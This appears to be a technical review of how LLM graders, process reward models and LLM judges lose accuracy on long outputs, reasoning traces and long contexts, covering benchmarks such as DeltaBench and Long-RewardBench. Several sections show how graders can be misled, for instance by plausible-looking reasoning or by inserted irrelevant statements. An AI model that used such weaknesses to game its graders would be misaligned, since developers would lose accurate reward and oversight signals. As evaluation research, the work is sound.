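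This explanation is less convincing for current graders, because general models that can serve as LLM judges had context windows of a million tokens by 2025, and developers usually train a model on long texts when they extend its window. But the data used to train a model for grading may still contain only short outputs. A classifier reward model computes its score from the last token, and in a 10,000-token report that token would then be far beyond any position the scoring layer was trained on. Whether this causes errors in practice is an open question.

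### Diluted attention

Attention has to divide a fixed total among all the tokens it covers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every token a relevance score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The conversion, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the token's score. If one relevant token leads each of n others by Δ points, it receives this share:

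weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 7, the token gets 69% of the attention among 500 others but only 10% among 10,000. These percentages depend heavily on Δ.

| Lead of the relevant token (Δ) | Weight among 500 others | Weight among 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 37% | 3% |
| 7 | 69% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 69% |
| 14.8 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows, if the network is fixed and the vocabulary is finite. This happens because one item's attention score can exceed the others' by only a limited amount. They also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

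Whether dilution matters at the length of a report depends on the leads real models produce. When Veličković and colleagues ran the small language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8. A head's lead can't exceed this gap, so the table shows the most favourable case for each head. Over 10,000 tokens, a head with the average gap would dilute badly, while the head with the largest gap could barely dilute at all. Keeping the same weight over 20 times as many tokens requires a lead only three points larger.

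Softmax can also fail in the opposite direction. *SSA* (2025) shows that an unusually large value can draw all of a head's attention to one token, even if that token is irrelevant. A grader can judge a report's tone from an average over many tokens, but to catch a single wrong figure, it has to pick that figure out from all the rest. If dilution affects graders, they should therefore start missing isolated errors before they misjudge general style. The weights are mathematically certain to shrink, but researchers have measured the resulting loss of accuracy only in small models and artificial tasks.

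### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models' accuracy depends on where information is in the input, as well as on how much text surrounds it. In the original experiments, as described in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), researchers moved a document containing the answer to a question among irrelevant documents, and separately asked models to find an entry in a long list of keys and values. Models were most accurate when the information was near the beginning or end and least accurate when it was in the middle.

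Training seems to be part of the cause. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) reports that the same pattern appeared in models trained from scratch on a mixture of short-term and long-term memory tasks. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that Hunyuan-A13B was weak at retrieving facts 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and that this weakness shrank substantially with more training on long text.

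Later tests of whether position matters have had mixed results. In texts of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best with material near the end, and often did better with the middle than with the start. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no effect of position when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that an instruction's place in a list of ten had no consistent effect on whether models followed it. *LooGLE v2* (2025) cut the middle out of long documents and then restored it in stages, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 16.0 to 24.2. The model therefore uses the middle, though the test doesn't show whether it uses the middle as well as the ends.

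These tests measure retrieval, which is a different task from checking a document for errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) comes closer to grading because it tested whether models could find errors in financial documents. They did best in the final third, less well in the first and worst in the middle. The comparison is only suggestive, because errors in different parts of a document may not be equally hard to spot. Planting the same error at several points in one document would settle that.

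A grader may judge wrongly even when it looks in the right place. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes in which one note had an error. The most common failure was to report an error in both notes. On one test set, the models cited the sentence with the real error in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. The notes in that set averaged about eight sentences, so neither their length nor neglect of their middle sentences can explain most of the failures.

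Longer inputs can also hurt performance when position isn't a problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As inputs grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when that information came right before the question, so moving the important passages to the end of a report would not reliably fix a grader's performance.

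### Many chances to err

A grader that checks every step has more opportunities for a false alarm in a long solution. If it wrongly flags a correct step with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n correct steps is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the grader flags 18% of error-free solutions with 20 steps and 87% of those with 200. Its specificity falls even though it judges each step just as accurately. To flag only 18% of error-free 200-step solutions, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

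The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent, but errors often have a common cause, such as notation that the grader misreads throughout a passage. Suppose the grader's false alarms always cover blocks of ten consecutive steps. It can still flag 1% of steps overall, but a 200-step solution now has only 20 separate chances for a false alarm, and the share of clean solutions that it flags drops from 87% to 18%.

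The error rate per step can also rise with length. Anil and colleagues tested models that wrote out their solutions to parity problems. The error rate stayed roughly constant in a model given worked examples in its prompt, but rose abruptly at unfamiliar lengths in models fine-tuned without them. Those models made more mistakes even on early steps when the whole problem was longer than those in training. These experiments measured errors in solving problems, and comparable measurements for graders would require long solutions that experts had confirmed to be correct.

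The effect of length also depends on how the user combines the verdicts. The formula applies when one flagged step is enough to reject the solution, which is nearly the case when a PRM's lowest step score is used as the score for the whole solution. Averaging the step scores keeps false alarms from accumulating, but it hides real errors. If a PRM scores one step at zero and all the others at one, the average is 0.95 for 20 steps and 0.995 for 200. A high rejection rate on long solutions doesn't prove that a grader is failing, because the generator's mistakes accumulate in the same way.

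### Reading once and writing out the check

Several of these arguments assume that the grader reads the output once and answers immediately, as a classifier reward model does. Such a grader's number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about parallel computation is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for some tasks at every length. One such task is tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects.

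A generative reward model or LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict doesn't face this limit in the same form. It runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, and can build on what it has already written. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer can solve problems thought to be beyond a single pass if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input's length.

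Even for graders that read once, the limit may not matter at realistic lengths. Liu and colleagues also show that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is always enough to track a fixed set of states. Going from 500 tokens to 10,000 is a little over four doublings, and each doubling requires only a constant number of extra layers. Large language models have dozens of layers, so depth alone doesn't rule out such a solution, though training may never produce it.

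Models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned to write out their steps still failed on longer problems. A 128-billion-parameter model did much better without fine-tuning when its prompt contained a few short worked examples, and it followed sequences of up to 20 coin flips with considerable accuracy. Liu and colleagues achieved perfect accuracy on longer strings by combining written steps with attention that favoured recent text.

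Reasoning also helped some models check real documents. In one breakdown of the results in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, it raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 17.6 to 38.6. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 13.7% to 39.3%, while recall rose from 24.7% to 38.0%. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes having the model first copy out the relevant evidence and then work from the copy, which turns a long task into a short one. This suits a question with a few relevant passages better than a report in which any sentence might be wrong. Writing out the checks also gives the grader more steps at which it can make a mistake.

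These experiments don't show at what length a real grader will fail. The parity models failed on strings of fewer than 40 bits, and graders with that limit would be useless even on ordinary chat answers. Changing one bit reverses the correct answer in parity, but most sentences in a report can change without affecting its quality much. The guarantees proved by Huang, Yang and colleagues also apply only to transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, and many current models use other kinds.

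Comparing two graders on short outputs may not show which will do better on long ones. Anil and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same data, varying only settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. The copies performed almost equally well at the training lengths but very differently at longer ones.

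## Long reasoning traces, from 2025

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write a long trace before giving a short final response. Developers wanted to grade these traces as well as the answers, to filter training data, reward good reasoning, or steer a generator while it was still working. PRMs were the natural choice because they score individual steps, but most had learned from short, orderly, finished solutions.

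*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traces from finished solutions, in which each step builds on the previous ones and leads towards the answer. In a trace, the generator tries an approach, goes back to an earlier step, revises an assumption or checks a result a second way. It may also make an assumption and never return to it, or repeat a subgoal it has already reached.

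One example concerns two capacitors connected in series. The generator first brings up the formula for a parallel connection, then switches to the correct one. Next, it calculates the uncertainty of the combined capacitance as about 4.33 picofarads, writes that the method may be wrong, and gets 6 picofarads by another method. The two figures follow different conventions for combining errors, so a grader has to work out which one the rest of the solution relies on, rather than simply mark one as a mistake.

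### How a withdrawn step affects the score

The rule for combining a PRM's step scores matters more when a trace contains withdrawn steps. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a trace 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.97. The second step contains an error, the generator corrects it in the third, and the final answer is right. A competing solution has step scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.72 and ends in a wrong answer.

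| Rule | Correct trace with a withdrawn error | Wrong solution | Solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | wrong |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.30 | wrong |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.74 | correct |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.72 | correct |

The minimum is the same as if the generator had never corrected the error, because nothing written afterwards can raise it. The product has the same weakness. Ranking by the mean selects the right solution here, but a second withdrawn step scored 0.20 would lower that solution's mean to 0.64 and reverse the choice.

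Using only the last score avoids the penalty, but it relies on the PRM to detect any uncorrected error. If the generator had not corrected the error and had reasoned correctly from it, a PRM that mainly compares each step with the one before might still give the last step 0.97.

Whether 0.20 is the right score for the second step depends on how developers labelled the training data. If the labels record whether a step is correct, a low score for a false statement is right, and the problem is the rule that combines the scores. If the labels come from sampled completions, the right score depends on how likely the generator is to reach the correct answer despite the error. A model that rarely revises earlier steps will usually fail after such an error, whereas a reasoning model may often recover. A PRM trained on completions from the first kind of model would underestimate the second kind's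 chance of recovering, even if it identified the error perfectly.

### Finding errors in long traces

In February 2025, He, Li and colleagues released DeltaBench, a benchmark that tests whether graders can locate errors in reasoning traces (*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*). It contains 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 cover mathematics, 373 cover programming, and the rest cover science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

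Splitting the traces at blank lines produced too many small steps for people to label, so He and colleagues had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask. A trace has 16 sections on average, so a typical section is about 276 tokens long. Annotators with postgraduate degrees recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it helped to reach the right answer, whether it introduced a new strategy, and whether it included a successful reflection on earlier work.

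By these labels, about 27% of the reasoning was redundant and about 68% of the reflections were useless. Automated checks had selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so ordinary traces may be less wasteful. The error label also applies only to the section, so a grader with a high score on DeltaBench can find faults but may still fail to recognise a trace that recovered from them.

The LLM judges had to list all the faulty sections in a trace. The PRMs return only scores, so He and colleagues needed a threshold below which a section would count as faulty. An earlier benchmark, ProcessBench, had supplied thresholds for shorter mathematical solutions. The team considered these unreliable for DeltaBench because its data differ so much from ProcessBench's. They set the threshold at μ − σ, where μ is the mean of a PRM's scores across DeltaBench and σ is the standard deviation. They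 then calculated F1 for each trace and averaged the results.

GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8%. On average, it found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.8% and GPT-4o 30.9%. Reasoning models scored lower, with 28.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 27.0% for o1-preview and 19.9% for o1-mini. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2%, slightly ahead of the 72-billion-parameter version at 26.4%. These figures date from February 2025 and cover models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, so current graders may do better.

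Some judges failed for reasons that had little to do with error detection. Small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs often solved the problem themselves instead of assessing the trace, and o1-preview tended to treat the trace as correct by default. Most judges did best on calculation errors (36% F1 for DeepSeek-V3) and worst on poor choices of strategy (23%).

### How much the threshold matters

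The PRM results depend heavily on the threshold. If a PRM scores half of the sections 0 and the other half 1, μ and σ are both 0.5 and the threshold is 0. The PRM then flags nothing, however well its zeros match the real errors.

He and colleagues also tried setting the threshold at the lowest 5% of a PRM's scores. They tried a measure without a threshold as well: the share of traces in which the lowest-scoring section is faulty.

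| PRM | F1 with μ − σ | F1 with lowest 5% | Lowest-scoring section is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2% | 46.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4% | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 12.0% | 30.9% | 12.6% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.2% | 23.5% | 31.6% |

With the second threshold, the smaller Qwen PRM beats GPT-4-turbo. He et al. think this threshold overestimates the PRMs, because it makes each one treat a fixed proportion of sections as wrong. But μ − σ appears to underestimate some of them. The Skywork PRM's F1 was only 2.2% with μ − σ, yet its lowest score fell on a faulty section in almost a third of the traces, far more often than the Llama-based PRM's did. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that PRM scores need recalibrating for long traces than that PRMs are worse than LLM judges at finding errors.

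He and colleagues also compared traces of different lengths. The LLM judges did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs' scores were more stable but lower overall. They attribute this to the judge having to process the whole trace at once, whereas a PRM assesses one section at a time. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer traces probably come from harder problems and usually have more sections in which a judge can miss an error or report one that isn't there. The PRMs' stability is not strong evidence of robustness, since their scores on short traces were already low and had little room to fall.

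### Letting a PRM guide a reasoning model

PRMs can guide generators as well as find errors. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could do this. At each step, the generator wrote five possible continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the PRM chose which to keep. The table gives the accuracy of a single unguided attempt, then the accuracy with guidance.

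| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
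| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Guidance helped all four standard mathematical models on every benchmark, but it lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the DeepSeek distillation's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 24% to 41.5%. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models, which this result contradicts, but the 41.5% may be a misprint. Without guidance, the same model solves only 32% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, and no other guided result exceeds the equivalent unguided figure.

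The evidence that guidance fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. MATH500 has 500 problems, so an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about two points, and the drops for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b are no larger than this. Qwen3-8B also had less to gain than Mathstral. A perfect grader choosing among four complete attempts would have raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500 from 74% to 75%, and Mathstral's from 40% to 58%. The other two reasoning models had more room for improvement than Qwen3-8B, but the PRM still failed to help them on MATH500.

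Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the PRM was never trained on text of this kind. They point out that DeepSeekMath, which also went through reinforcement learning but writes no separate trace, benefited from guidance. The selection method could also be responsible. A reasoning model needs to express doubt and try alternatives, and always keeping the step with the highest score might remove the detours that lead to a correction. The researchers didn't compare other ways of selecting steps.

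### What the PRM responds to

Dontsov and colleagues then collected 12,000 steps from each generator and recorded the PRM's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each layer, they fitted a linear model, called a probe, that predicted the PRM's final score from these activations.

On the standard models' solutions, the probes explained almost none of the variation in scores in the early layers and predicted scores well only in the second half of the network. On reasoning traces, they already explained over 60% of the variation at the second layer. Early layers mostly carry simple information about the text, so the researchers infer that the PRM scores traces by their surface features. The result is consistent with that inference, but a probe shows only that a layer contains information. For instance, if expressions of doubt usually come with weak reasoning, a probe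 on an early layer could predict the score from the wording even if later layers assessed the reasoning properly.

To identify the features involved, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will have a recognisable meaning. The dictionary for each layer had 32,768 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. The researchers looked at layer 15 and gave each feature a preference score:

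preference = activation on reasoning traces / (activation on reasoning traces + activation on standard solutions)

A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally active on reasoning traces and standard solutions. The researchers required a score above 0.7, meaning the feature is at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning traces. They compared the two in 72 combinations of models and datasets, tested the candidate features on 36 more, and kept 50. After inspecting the text that activated them, they judged that 10 responded to mathematical content and 40 to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters.

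This is the source of the paper's headline finding that 80% of the features respond to formatting. The 80% is a share of 50 features, which the researchers selected from 32,768 because they distinguish traces from standard solutions. Traces are formatted differently from standard solutions, so a search for distinguishing features would probably find formatting even in a PRM that graded traces well. The figure does not mean that 80% of all the PRM's features respond to formatting, or that formatting determines 80% of its score.

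Dontsov and colleagues also did not switch these features off to see whether the scores changed, or reformat a trace to look like a standard solution and score it again. The results therefore show that the PRM detects the style of reasoning traces, but not that the style causes its errors. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one PRM, did not have access to all of its training data, and relied partly on their own interpretation of the features.

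### Judges that see the reasoning

An LLM judge can use a reasoning trace as evidence about an answer without grading each step. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether this helps. Their judges saw a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning, and replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Another model had produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with the known solution.

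The paper reports mistakes as shares of all answers. The table below shows its results on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, converted to sensitivity (the share of correct answers accepted) and specificity (the share of wrong answers rejected). Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it.

| Generator | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
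| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 70% → 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 55% → 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 71% → 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 74% → 98% | 77% → 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94% → 97% | 83% → 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78% → 98% | 82% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 78% | 88% → 37% |

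When the weak judge, Qwen3-8B, graded answers that Qwen3-8B had also written, it rejected half of the wrong ones if it saw the answers alone, but only 14% if it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues found that stronger judges were more selective and could sometimes use the reasoning to catch errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning.

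But that gain depends on the share of answers that were correct. Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's were, so a judge could raise its accuracy by rejecting more answers. Claude rejected more of the wrong answers but also far more of the correct ones. If half the answers had been correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's would still have risen from about 73% to 76%.

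The choice of generator affected the results even more than the choice of judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the reasoning, GPT-4o's specificity fell from 83% to 13%, and even Claude accepted most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when wrong, although they didn't measure this. A judge that appears reliable on traces from a weak generator may therefore fail on traces from a stronger one.

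The opposite problem occurs on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model judged these answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it then accepted 99% of them. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

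Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to find out what the judges were responding to. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct.

| Judge | Answers accepted with original reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
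| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost nothing after the change, so it must have rejected nearly all the correct answers. Replacing the facts with false statements lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate further, to 47.6% with the statements at the start, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 23.4%. The interruption alone was therefore enough to change many verdicts. For Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, it also had a much larger effect at the start, which is a concern for traces that recover from a false start.

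These experiments varied the presence and quality of the reasoning, but not its length. The judges also had to answer without writing any reasoning. A judge that checks the claims before giving a verdict might be harder to mislead. The prompt reserved "certain" for cases where the judge was sure, so some of the extra rejections may reflect reasonable doubt about an answer with strange reasoning.

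### Training PRMs on traces

If PRMs fail on traces because they learned from finished solutions, training them on traces should help. Zou and colleagues first tested existing PRMs. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score the traces and final responses of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini reasoning model on 1,000 problems. The two models' scores overlapped heavily for traces and separated more clearly for final responses. This suggests that the PRM distinguishes quality less well in traces than in final responses, but the individual traces had no quality labels, and the test assumes that the two models differ in quality.

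Their own model, ReasonFlux-PRM, learns from a reward for each step and a reward for the whole trace. The step reward combines three scores:

- **Alignment** measures how similar the step's meaning is to the corresponding step of the final response.
- **Quality** is GPT-4o's assessment of the step's logic, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response.
- **Coherence** measures how closely the step follows from the previous one, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

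A step the model later withdraws may have little in common with the final response, so alignment alone would penalise useful exploration. Zou and colleagues added the quality score partly to prevent this. They also weight the three scores with a softmax, which gives the highest score the most weight. If a step scores 0.2 for alignment, 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for coherence, the weights are about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, and the combined reward is 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a simple average.

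The reward for the whole trace is based on its strategy, which GPT-4o summarises as a template. Another model then follows the template in several attempts at the problem, and the reward is the share of attempts that succeed. A trace with several wrong turns can thus earn a high reward if its overall strategy works. ReasonFlux-PRM scores a new trace by adding the mean of the step rewards to α times the reward for the whole trace, where α sets the balance between the two.

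In the main test, each PRM chose 1,000 traces from a pool of 59,000, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. The table shows each fine-tuned model's accuracy on two editions of the AIME mathematics competition, a broader set of mathematics problems and a set of advanced science questions.

| Who or what chose the traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
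|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reading traces | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reading final responses | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

ReasonFlux-PRM did better than much larger PRMs and beat human selection by an average of 4.7 points. The AIME figures are imprecise because the 2024 set has 30 problems and the 2025 set only 15. The lead over human selection in 2024 amounts to two problems. The gains of about six points on the larger benchmarks are more convincing. Among the older PRMs, Math-Shepherd chose worse data than random selection did, while the large Qwen PRM chose much better data than random selection, even when scoring traces.

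Zou and colleagues also added PRM scores to the reward for correct final answers in reinforcement learning. Scores from ReasonFlux-PRM raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by an average of five points across the four benchmarks, compared with using the correct-answer reward alone. Scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B raised it by about two. Dontsov and colleagues found that a PRM from the same family didn't help reasoning models when it chose every step. The two results are compatible, because the reward for correct answers can offset some of the PRM's mistakes in reinforcement learning, but there is no such reward to correct a PRM that chooses every step.

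The training labels also have weaknesses. The alignment score pairs each step of the trace with the step at the same position in the final response. This assumes that both have the same number of steps, but a trace with detours usually has more. The quality labels come from GPT-4o, which had an F1 of only 30.9% when He and colleagues asked it to find errors in traces, although seeing the final response may make errors easier to find. The reward for the whole trace also depends on the problem's difficulty, because a model may solve an easy problem even with a poor template.

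The reward for overall strategy still mattered to the results. When Zou and colleagues reduced its weight, α, from 1.0 to 0.1 while selecting training data, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 81.2%, and the number of AIME 2025 problems solved fell from five out of 15 to one. Judging the overall strategy may therefore have contributed more than scoring the steps.

ReasonFlux-PRM also outperformed the older PRMs at best-of-N selection, and its advantage grew with N. But the researchers had fine-tuned the generator in that test on examples that ReasonFlux-PRM had selected, so its outputs may have suited that PRM unusually well. These experiments measure the final accuracy of generators, which doesn't show how the PRM scores a step that the generator later withdraws. Researchers could test this with pairs of correct traces that differ only in whether the generator makes an error and then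 corrects it.

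## Short answers to long contexts, from October 2025

A grader may have to read a long document to grade a one-sentence answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three runs. When it also had the passages, it found that one of them gave a price per square foot.

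Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims labeled by whether a source supports them. Giving the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 50%) from between 56.5% and 58.7% to between 77.5% and 79.5%. A grader therefore needs the source, which in practice may be a contract, a codebase or a long conversation.

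### Long-RewardBench

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, built Long-RewardBench to test graders on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens (128K). It has 1,900 cases covering question answering, summarisation, safety, learning from examples in the prompt, citation, code and mathematics. In 1,000 of them, the grader picks the better of two responses. In the other 900, called best-of-N, the grader has to rank a full set of two, three or four responses, not just pick the best.

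The team often damaged the context they gave the generator so that some responses would be worse than others. They removed documents that held the answer, cut off part of the text, or inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens. They then used an automatic metric to score each response against a reference answer, and these scores determined the labels.

Summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It therefore rewards similar wording rather than accuracy. Suppose the reference is "The court rejected the appeal on 4 May". A summary that replaces "rejected" with "accepted" still shares seven of the eight words, while "Judges dismissed the challenge in early May" shares only two, so the false summary would score higher. The team made such mistakes less likely by using pairs whose scores were far apart, with one response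 typically scoring 40% to 80% higher than the other.

In a first experiment, Tang and colleagues gave four generative graders pairs from two tasks, questions about a single document and synthetic long-form reasoning. They divided the contexts into seven length intervals of 150 cases each. Under 1,000 tokens, the best grader, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, judged nearly every single-document pair correctly. At 4K tokens, all four graders scored below 50%, which the paper describes as effectively no better than choosing at random. None consistently rose above 50% at greater lengths, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on long-form reasoning at 128K.

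### Scores too low for guessing

Llama-3.3-70B most likely scored 0% because it returned almost no valid verdicts, which count as errors. A grader that guessed on 150 pairs would score about 50%, with a standard error of four points, so it would very rarely score below 38% and practically never get all 150 wrong. Choosing the worse response every time would also give 0%, but the model would have had to tell the two responses apart perfectly.

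The team's inspection of the replies supports this. On long inputs, graders often ignored the required format or judged without using the context, and some wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't report how often each occurred.

The results for all the pair tasks show the same problem more clearly:

| Context length | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
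|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 44.0% | 74.9% | 61.4% | 57.9% |
| 8K | 13.6% | 59.7% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| 16K | 0% | 44.5% | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| 32K | 0% | 32.8% | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 0% | 45.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% |
| 128K | 0% | 36.5% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

Gemma 2's zeros occurred because the inputs did not fit in its context window of about 8,000 tokens. The collapse at 4K doesn't hold across the whole benchmark. Three of the four graders from the first experiment appear in these wider results, and all three scored above 50% at 4K.

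Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at 128K than at 4K, probably because the mix of tasks changes with length. Questions about a single document make up 4% of the benchmark's cases at 4K and 45% at 128K, while summaries fall from 36% to 20%. The difference between one grader's scores at two lengths therefore mixes the effects of length and task, but different graders can be compared at the same length without this problem.

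*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted in their context window than when it had to be cut. But most judges fell short of the best model even on prompts that fitted, so overflowing context windows are not the only cause of errors.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the graders. They used gradients to estimate which tokens most influenced the output and compared these with the tokens that received the most attention. Some influential tokens received little attention, and some irrelevant text received a lot. This is consistent with diluted attention, but the analysis doesn't show that the mismatch grows with length.

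### Stretching the context window

As a possible fix, the team extended the context window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a generative reward model, from 32K to 128K tokens using two standard methods. Both methods somewhat improved its accuracy on long contexts but significantly reduced its accuracy on the short answers in RewardBench. At 128K, the extended models also showed a strong bias related to length.

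The first method, YaRN, changes how the model represents position. Many language models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its internal representation by an angle proportional to the position. The attention between two tokens depends partly on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart they are. Some pairs of numbers rotate so slowly that they don't complete a full turn within the training length, so longer texts produce angles that didn't occur in training.

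To stretch a window from 32K to 128K, YaRN divides the rotation speed of these slow pairs by four, which keeps their angles within the range seen in training. It leaves the fastest pairs unchanged to preserve information about neighbouring words. But in the slow pairs, a distance of 400 tokens now produces the angle that 100 tokens did before, even in a short text. Unless the grader has been trained on the new scale, it may misread distances it used to handle well. YaRN is still a common choice for generators. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), for example, uses it to extend Qwen3-8B from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, as the model's developers recommend.

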